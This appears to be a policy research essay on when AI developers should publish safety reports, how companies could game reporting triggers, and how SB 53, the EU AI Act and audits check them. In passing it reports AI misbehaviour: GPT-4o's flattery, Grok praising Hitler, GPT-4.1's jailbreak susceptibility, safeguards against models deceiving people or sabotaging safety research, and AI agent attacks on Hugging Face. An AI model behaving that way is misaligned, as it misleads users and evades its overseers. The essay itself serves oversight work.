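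If every release had at least a short document, less would depend on arguments about which releases need a full report. The public would still have the short document if the trigger for full reports missed a significant release. Critics could also be more specific. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, they could object only that it was missing. With GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI explained that it skipped the Critical tests because the model scored low on the High tests, so critics can question whether that reason is good enough.

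Even the shortest document should name the baseline, describe the changes and report any results that got worse. It should also list the standard tests that the developer skipped and explain why. The GPT-5.3 Instant report has no jailbreak results and no explanation for their absence, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI skipped the tests or ran them and left the results out.

The case for concentrating effort on frontier models is stronger when it concerns how thoroughly to evaluate each model. Outside experts have limited time, and it makes sense for them to spend most of it on a model such as Astra. Luna's developer can run automated tests and rely on Astra's results where they apply. But the lower jailbreak scores show that Astra's results on resistance to misuse don't apply to Luna, so Luna needs its own tests for that.

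## How developers could avoid each test, and who checks

Developers sometimes have a reason to avoid triggering a safety report, and they can avoid every trigger to some extent. How far they can do so depends on what the trigger measures and on whether anyone outside the company can check if a release meets it.

Williams and colleagues look for criteria that track risk closely, are easy to measure and hard to game, and do not cover too many harmless cases. They wrote to help regulators decide which downstream modifiers to cover, not which of a developer's own releases need a report. The table gives their verdicts on seven criteria.

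| Criterion | Ease of measurement | Gaming and other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the modification | Relatively easy | Somewhat gameable; misses cheap changes |
| Compute used | Relatively easy | Somewhat gameable; misses changes that need little compute |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Relatively easy | Somewhat gameable; misses other kinds of change |
| Type of modification | Relatively easy | Ignores the size of the change; developers may find new techniques |
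| Type of fine-tuning data | Data may be hard to classify | Misses changes other than fine-tuning |
| Capability gain, or a safety case that no longer holds | Requires tests after the change | No gaming risk listed |
| Rise in computation per answer | Only after the change | Applies to some techniques only |

The three criteria they call gameable measure how much money, compute or data a developer puts into the modification. The developer controls these amounts directly and can stop wherever it likes.

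Williams and colleagues do not list gaming as a weakness of capability tests. That may be reasonable for a small company that relies on public benchmarks, but the original developer of a frontier model has more freedom to game the tests. It chooses which tests to run, at what settings and against which earlier model, and it decides how to divide its work into releases. Unlike a downstream modifier, however, it has complete training records, so it cannot claim not to know how much compute the original training used.

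### Stopping just below a threshold

A developer can avoid a trigger set at a fourfold increase in compute by stopping at 3.9 times. Williams and colleagues point out that it could also restructure a training run to need less compute. The developer might then make up the missing capability through distillation or by using more computation per answer. The European Commission allows a 30% margin for error in compute estimates, which gives developers further room to stay below a threshold.

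Stopping training just below a threshold to avoid a rule does less harm when the threshold measures danger directly. Suppose a rule requires a report once a model succeeds at half the tasks on a cyberattack test, and the developer stops training at 49%. The model is then a little worse at cyberattacks, which is some benefit to the public. If the developer instead stops just below a compute threshold, the model may be no safer.

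Leaving a phrase like "substantially modified" undefined does not necessarily stop companies from gaming it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms under two kinds of fixed rule, one precise enough for a computer to apply and the other ambiguous. In 30 runs of each, the firms settled into gaming the boundary of what the rule allowed. Rules that adapted to counter gaming reduced this behaviour by 0.032 on the paper's measure of conduct near the boundary, and also reduced harm to consumers. The simulated firms were not AI developers, so we can infer little about developers from the size of the effect, but the result is evidence that ambiguous rules can be gamed too.

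### Splitting one update into several

A developer can also avoid a test by dividing a large change into small ones. For example, if the trigger is a fourfold increase in training compute, the developer could release a series of updates that each raise the total by 25%.

| Update | Multiple of the previous version | Multiple of the last documented model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
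| 3 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.05 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 3.81 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 4.77 |

The developer never has to write another report if the rule compares each version with its predecessor. Comparing each version with the last documented model would require a report at the seventh update, because seven 25% increases multiply to about 4.77. With a twofold trigger, the same comparison would require one at the fourth.

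The constant 25% also makes later updates look smaller than they are, because each one adds 25% to a larger total. If the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP, the first update adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ and the seventh adds about 9.5 × 10²⁴, nearly as much as the original training.

Developers could also avoid capability tests by splitting a large update into smaller ones, and measurement noise makes this easier. Five updates that each moved a model by 2 points in the same direction would each look like noise on tests like Kaplan's, although together they would move it by 10.

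Measuring from the last documented model requires the developer to keep that model available for new tests. The rule also has to specify what counts as documentation, and only a full report should reset the baseline. If any published note could reset it, a developer could issue a single page after the sixth update and restart the count. A time limit, like the Code of Practice's six-monthly updates, also helps because it applies however small the changes are.

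A series of small updates is not by itself evidence of avoidance. Developers release often because customers want improvements, and changes can build up without anyone planning it. The Instant models' scores on sexual content involving minors fell this way over four generations.

### Choosing the baseline and the benchmark

Suppose a developer has documented a fast model that scores 40% on a cyberattack test and a reasoning model that scores 58%. It now releases a new fast model that scores 60%. If a ten-point gain triggers a report, the release needs one when compared with the old fast model but not when compared with the reasoning model. Both comparisons are accurate, so the developer can avoid the report by choosing the second. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 partly on its gains over GPT-4o, then justified the lack of a report by saying the model was behind the frontier.

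Under the Code of Practice, a developer may have several older models that could serve as the safe reference model. It would have a reason to pick the most capable one, since a new model is less likely to outscore it. A rule can prevent this by fixing the baseline in advance, for example as the last documented model in the same product line.

Developers have similar freedom in choosing benchmarks, since two tests of the same skill can show different gains, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model's true gain is exactly at the threshold, so any one test is equally likely to put it above or below. If the developer runs five independent tests instead of one, the chance of at least one result below the threshold rises from 50% to 97%, and the developer can report only that result. Real tests overlap in what they measure, so the advantage would be smaller. Requiring developers to name their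 tests before they see the results, and to publish all the results, would remove most of this advantage.

Sometimes no suitable benchmark exists. Transformer's *Going in blind*, a newsletter article from February 2026, reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests. It had also roughly reached the scores that Anthropic used to rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees, who judged that the model probably fell short of that level.

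Anthropic disclosed both the survey and its remaining uncertainty. But outsiders cannot repeat a staff survey the way they can repeat a benchmark, and the staff surveyed work for a company that wants to release the model.

### Calling a release a preview

Google kept the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro while opening the model to all its free users. By contrast, OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 did restrict access. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time.

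A rule based on who can use the model, rather than on its label, would easily separate these two cases. If anyone can get access by signing up or paying, the model is public. Invitation-only previews are harder to classify. California's exemption for development and evaluation plainly covers a few outside testers, but a developer might stretch it to cover thousands of customers who have agreed to send feedback. Limiting the number of testers or the length of a preview would make that harder.

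### Avoidance or honest disagreement

A favourable classification does not prove that a developer set out to avoid a report. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute over SB 53 that illustrates this difficulty. The law makes developers' own safety frameworks binding. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

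OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". On its reading, the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its staff's judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

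This dispute was about promised safeguards rather than a missing report, since OpenAI had published a safety report with the model. But a company and its critics could easily have a similar dispute over whether an update was "substantially modified", with the company reading its own test more narrowly than its critics do. OpenAI did explain its interpretation in the safety report, which a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to do. But it published the explanation only on release, after the model had received its High rating, and the interpretation spared it the extra safeguards.

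Proving avoidance would require evidence of how the company made its decision. Such evidence might show that the company chose the baseline after seeing the results, that it abandoned its usual practice for a single release, or that employees cited avoiding a report as the reason in an internal message. For the disputed releases of 2025, outsiders know what Google and OpenAI called their models but not why they chose those names. If developers had to record their baseline, tests and threshold before testing a new version, an investigator could more easily tell a bad-faith decision from a mistaken one.

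### When the developer decides

California lets developers classify their own releases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This principle comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, adds that disclosure leaves companies more room to experiment than prior approval would. Self-classification is also quick because developers don't have to wait for an official before releasing a harmless update.

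Verification under SB 53 is weak. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A missing report is especially hard to catch this way, because a developer that wrongly decides an update is minor publishes nothing for journalists to question.

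Whistleblowers could report developers that avoid a test, but California's whistleblower protections might not cover an engineer who compared an update with its baseline. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents.

The penalties are also small. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. The section applies to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish reports, but faces no fine under this section if it does not.

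A large developer can be penalized both for failing to publish a required report and for failing to follow its own framework, so one wrong classification might count as two violations. The maximum penalty would then be $2 million, which is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a wider investigation than about the fine.

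Even an Attorney General who investigates may learn little. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the complaint is accurate, Bonta had trouble getting internal records even with subpoenas and a known incident to investigate. An update that nobody outside the company had noticed would be harder to investigate.

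California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not on a missing safety report (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

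A company may face higher costs under general law than under SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. But neither his lawsuit nor the Midas Project's complaint tests what happens to a developer that wrongly decides it does not owe a report.

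### When a regulator hears about each release

Under a notification system, the developer still classifies the release but must report its decision and reasons to an authority. Officials could then review a year's notices together and see when several small updates add up to a large one. They could also compare how different companies treat similar changes. This works only if developers must also report updates they consider minor, because those are the ones they might have misclassified.

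The European Commission has much stronger powers than California's Attorney General has under SB 53. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, test the model. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

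These powers help only when officials know what to ask for. If a developer includes a large change in a routine update and does not report it, the Commission may have no reason to demand the test results.

The US government went well beyond requiring notification for GPT-5.6. Officials could assess the model before its public release and control who used it, which Hashim calls a de facto licensing regime. He welcomed the government's willingness to act but criticised it for doing so without defined standards or benchmarks for what makes a model safe to release. Officials cannot tell from access alone which changes to a model matter, and companies cannot prepare for a test that nobody has written down. Altman told the government that the arrangement was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach.

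### Outside audits

An auditor inside the company could see training logs, unpublished test results and the discussions that led to a classification. These records would reveal most of the methods described above, including splitting and selective use of benchmarks.

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that California's vetoed SB 1047 originally included third-party audits and that SB 53 omitted them. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that would have required third-party assessments. Wiener predicts that audit provisions could return under the next governor. In June 2026, Google also called for audits of frontier models under government oversight, according to Hashim. Illinois will require annual independent audits under a law whose core duties begin in 2028.

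An auditor could find errors by examining only a sample of releases. Suppose a developer makes 30 updates in a year, about the rate at which Google publishes model cards, and wrongly treats three as minor. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the three. If the developer misclassified only one, the chance falls to a third. The auditor could improve these odds by starting with the updates that used the most compute or changed test scores the most.

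However, a model released just after one annual audit could be in use for almost a year before the next, and the developer may have replaced it by then. Annual audits are therefore better at showing whether a company applies its test consistently than at stopping a particular release. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to accept borderline decisions, which is an argument for the government oversight that Google proposed.

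An audit is also only as strict as the rule it checks. If a company defines substantial modification so narrowly that almost no update qualifies, the auditor can truthfully report that the company followed its own test.

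## The tests applied to the 2025 releases, singly and combined

A trigger can miss the releases that matter even when the developer is honest and the auditor is thorough. The five disputed releases of 2025 allow a rough comparison of the tests. These releases are not a random sample, because they were disputed only after critics noticed a missing report, so they can show what kinds of release a test misses but not how often it misses them.

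### One version of each test, and two controls

Most of the tests have several versions, and the results depend on which one a regulator picks. The table uses one version of each. As controls, it also applies the tests to a price cut and to a faster way of running a model that gives identical outputs, which hardly anyone would want documented. Both kinds of change are ordinary. When OpenAI launched GPT‑4.1, for example, it raised its discount on repeatedly sent text from 50% to 75% and sped up the software that runs its models, according to *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

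| Test | Version applied here | Flags a price cut? | Flags faster running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least double the previous model in the line | No | No |
| Capability or behaviour | A change of five points on a standard test, or a new danger threshold crossed | No | No |
| Tools and modalities | A new tool, or a new type of input or output | No | No |
| Reach | A million people gain a version they could not use before | Only if enough people join | No |
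| Substantial modification | California's rule, for models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No |
| Earlier report still holds | A main conclusion has failed, or no report exists | Only if use outgrows the safeguards | Only if speed adds danger |
| Every release | Any new model or variant, or a change to weights or standing instructions | No | Only if sold as a separate variant |

The tests raise few false alarms on the controls here, but cruder versions would raise many more. A rule requiring a report for every change to a model above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover price cuts as well as new models. The number of such models is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and each could have many updates a year.

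The control case, a model that only runs faster, is harder to judge than it looks. Pacchiardi and colleagues exempt changes that leave the outputs the same, but they assume that the model still interacts with people and its surroundings at a similar pace. A model that can attempt ten times as many break-ins in an hour may be more dangerous even if each attempt is the same. Developers also have to check that the outputs are identical, because some ways of speeding up a model, such as compressing it, can change its answers.

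Small updates to a model's style, such as OpenAI's change to GPT-5.2 Instant's tone in February 2026, are more likely to cause false alarms. The reach test would flag that update because so many people use ChatGPT, and a rule covering every release would flag it too. The behaviour test might also flag it, depending on scores that OpenAI did not give in its release note.

### Verdicts on the five releases

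In the next table, "undetermined" means public information is not enough to answer the question. The verdicts apply to launch day or the first few days after it.

| Test | Deep research | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o update | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Missed | Missed |
| Capability or behaviour | Caught | Caught | Caught | Undetermined | Caught |
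| Tools and modalities | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Reach | Undetermined | Caught | Undetermined | Caught | Undetermined |
| Substantial modification | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Missed | Caught |
| Earlier report still holds | Caught | Caught | Caught | Undetermined | Caught |
| Every release | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Only the rule covering every release is certain to catch all five, by definition. The capability test and the check on the earlier report each catch four. OpenAI's own test, whether a model is at the frontier, would have missed both GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier had some basis even in programming, the model's strongest subject. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly scored 70% on a software repair test, compared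 with 54.6% for GPT-4.1.

### What the compute estimates can settle

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list includes o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but Epoch calls those three judgments "speculative" and gives no figures, so nobody outside the companies can check for a doubling. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than the doubling the test is supposed to detect.

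Epoch has better figures for Grok, putting Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's training run was the largest known, but only about 9% larger than Grok 3's. Epoch separately estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total would be 8.9 × 10²⁶, slightly less than double Grok 3's. The number of hours is uncertain because Epoch had to assume how far xAI scaled up its training.

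The doubling test would easily have covered Grok 4 if it had counted only post-training compute. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

A company's new flagship can use less training compute than an earlier model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI used less partly because scaling up would have taken more time in a competitive market. A doubling test with GPT-4.5 as the baseline would therefore not have covered GPT-5. More compute also does not guarantee a large advantage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4.

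For the GPT-4o update, "missed" is an inference. Epoch estimates that training the original model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling that total would have required the same amount of compute again, which is implausible for an update to a model already in ChatGPT.

California's test applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is limited by the same shortage of figures. The law came after all five releases, so none was subject to it. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o were too low by the average factor of 2.2, the true figure would be about 8.4 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. Grok 4 is well above the threshold and would count as a new frontier model, so if the law had applied, xAI could not have avoided a report by defining "substantially modified" narrowly.

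### Which baseline, and which report?

Whether GPT-4.1 passes the capability test depends on the benchmark and the model it is compared with. OpenAI reported that it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on software repair but 4.5 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which is too small a gain to meet a five-point trigger. OpenAI also compared it with o3-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1 scored 5.3 points higher on software repair but 39.2 points lower on a mathematics competition. The GPT-5 card, published later, includes a table that pairs each new model with its predecessor. A similar table, published before testing, would have established which model to compare GPT-4.1 with.

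A change in grading can also raise a score by more than the five-point trigger, even when the model is unchanged. OpenAI says in a footnote that using a model instead of a simple text search to read the final answer raised GPT-4o's score on graduate-level science questions from about 46% to 54%.

Grok 4 is a clearer case, but the result still depends on the threshold. It scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize said this was nearly double the previous best for a commercial model, in a post reproduced by gihyo.jp (2025). Grok 4 therefore beat every earlier commercial model, presumably including Grok 3, by nearly eight points or more. That meets a five-point trigger, but we would need Grok 3's own score to tell whether it meets a ten-point trigger.

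It is harder to decide whether an earlier report still covered GPT-4.1. According to TechCrunch (2025), Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI argued that the model added no new modalities and did not surpass o3. But on launch day, the public could not yet use o3 or read its safety report, and GPT-4.1 had the highest software repair score of any model in OpenAI's launch table, including o1 and o3-mini. Two days later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that o3, which scored higher still, did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. From then on, OpenAI had reasonable evidence that GPT-4.1 did not reach that level either.

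The o3 report was much weaker evidence about misuse. OpenAI trains its reasoning models, including o3, to reason through its safety policies before answering, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI's own results, published in May, were mixed. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test on which o3 did better. The table marks GPT-4.1 as caught because conclusions about jailbreaks would not carry over from another model's report, even if conclusions about catastrophic risk might.

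Grok 4 had no earlier report to check, because xAI had not published safety testing for previous versions either (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A rule that required an update only when an earlier report had become wrong would benefit a company that had never written one. The version applied here avoids this by also requiring a report when no earlier one exists.

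### New abilities and new audiences

Deep research qualifies under the tools test because it has a browser. Grok 4 qualifies because of its built-in web search and code execution, and because of Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on a problem together, as described in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night*. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not qualify, since it was more capable but added no new type of input or output. Google describes the whole series as natively multimodal reasoning models.

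GPT-4.1 could read up to 1 million tokens at once, enough for a large software project, while GPT-4o could read 128,000. A longer input limit is not a new tool or modality, so a rule would cover this change only if it listed input length.

Three releases have undetermined results on the reach test because their developers first offered the models to paying subscribers or through an API, without saying how many people had access. GPT-4.1 mini would probably have met the test when it became available to free ChatGPT users, but that was a month after launch.

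### The release that most tests might miss

Only two of the tests would certainly have required documentation for the GPT-4o update, the one release that its developer withdrew. Both would also have required it for a harmless update to the same product, because they depend on the product's audience or on whether anything changed. The behaviour test could have identified the real problem, the model's flattery, but only if OpenAI had included a measure of it. The company published no before-and-after scores for the version it withdrew, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change would have looked or which conclusions of the earlier report the update contradicted.

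A similar problem arises with changes made through instructions, which a rule limited to new training could miss. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The update included new standing instructions, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. Within days the chatbot was praising Adolf Hitler. xAI also used new instructions to correct unwanted behaviour in Grok 4 and published the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which gave outsiders a record of the change but not a safety assessment.

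### Missing reports and late reports

A better trigger helps when a developer wrongly decides that it does not owe a report, but not when the developer accepts that it owes one and publishes it late.

The trigger for requiring a safety report failed for GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o update. OpenAI decided that neither needed a separate report, and the voluntary pledges did not clearly contradict that decision. A capability test would have required a report on GPT-4.1, and a rule covering every release would have required one for both.

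OpenAI had promised a card for deep research, and Google had promised one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problem was timing. OpenAI also said it had tested its model before launch, and Google told Nolan and Kahn the same about its own. If that is accurate, both could have published at least a summary on launch day.

Google's policy made delay likely, because the company publishes each model family's technical report only after the models are generally available. Google DeepMind dates the latest version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card June 27, 94 days after the model's release. The policy could also lead to missing reports. Bankston pointed out in Fortune that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for subjects such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

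Grok 4 is harder to classify. xAI had not joined the White House pledges but had signed the Seoul commitments, which require disclosure but set no deadline. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed or would be published. Outsiders cannot tell whether a report is late or will never be published if the company has promised neither a report nor a date.

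A deadline linked to access, such as California's requirement to publish before or when a model is deployed, addresses lateness. The report must also describe the version that is deployed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) mentions an earlier OpenAI safety report with results for a different version from the one the company deployed. A report with that flaw would mislead readers even if it met the deadline.

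### Requiring any one test, or all of them

The tests miss different releases, so a regulator could combine them. Suppose three independent tests each catch 60% of significant releases and wrongly flag 10% of the others. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates.

If any one test is enough to require a report, the rule misses a significant release only when all three tests miss it. The chance of that is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so the rule catches about 94% of significant releases. It exempts a trivial release only if all three tests clear it, which happens about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If all three tests must agree to require a report, the rule catches only about 22% of significant releases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The last column assumes 100 releases, ten of them significant.

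| Rule | Significant releases caught | Trivial releases flagged | Full reports per 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 60% | 10% | 15 |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% | 34 |
| At least two of three | 65% | 2.8% | 9 |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 2 |

Requiring a release to meet two of the three tests catches slightly more of the significant releases than a single test does, with far fewer false alarms. It still misses about a third of the significant releases, so it suits a regulator who worries more about unnecessary reports than about missing ones.

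Real tests are not independent, because the same events trigger several of them. A major new model often uses more compute, scores higher and comes with new tools. Tests can also miss the same releases. Suppose that 20% of significant releases are changes in behaviour, like the GPT-4o update, which none of the three tests can detect, and that each test independently catches 75% of the rest. Each test would still catch 60% overall, but requiring documentation when any one test is met would catch 79% of significant releases, rather than the 94% expected if the tests were fully independent. If the three tests always gave the same result, combining them would be no different from using one.

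Having tests with different weaknesses therefore matters more than having many tests. Of the five releases, the compute and tools tests together are certain to catch only deep research and Grok 4. A rule that accepted either capability or reach would catch all five, because reach adds the GPT-4o update. A rule that required both would certainly catch only Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if reach alone were enough, every small change to a popular chatbot would also need a full report.

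### Cheap signals, then a short assessment

A two-stage rule is meant to keep the wide coverage while requiring fewer full reports. A release first gets a short assessment if it shows any one of several easily checked signals, which could include further training, a new tool, wider access or new standing instructions. The assessment then determines whether the release needs a full report.

Suppose the first stage uses the same three independent tests, and the short assessment sends 90% of the significant releases it sees on to a full report and exempts 80% of the trivial ones. The whole process then catches 84% of significant releases (0.936 × 0.9) and wrongly requires full reports for about 5% of trivial ones (0.271 × 0.2).

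| Per 100 releases, ten of them significant | Any-one rule | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short assessments | 0 | 34 |
| Full reports | 34 | 13 |
| Significant releases without a full report | 0.6 | 1.6 |

If a short assessment takes a tenth of the work of a full report, the two-stage rule takes about half as much work as the any-one rule. However, one more significant release would get only a short assessment instead of a full report.

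The first stage has to flag releases readily, because a release that sets off no signal never reaches the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method for guaranteeing in advance a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A small amount of training is therefore a poor reason to skip the short assessment.

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes that an outside team run a short standard set of tests on every major release that lacks a substantive system card. The set could begin with two tests of biological skills, one test of attacks on blockchain programs, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Once the team had access to the model, it could run the tests without waiting for the developer.

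A two-stage rule would almost certainly have required full reports for deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI might have relied on o3's results for catastrophic risks and published new results on jailbreaks. A short assessment of the GPT-4o update might still have missed the model's flattery unless someone had read enough of its ordinary conversations to notice.
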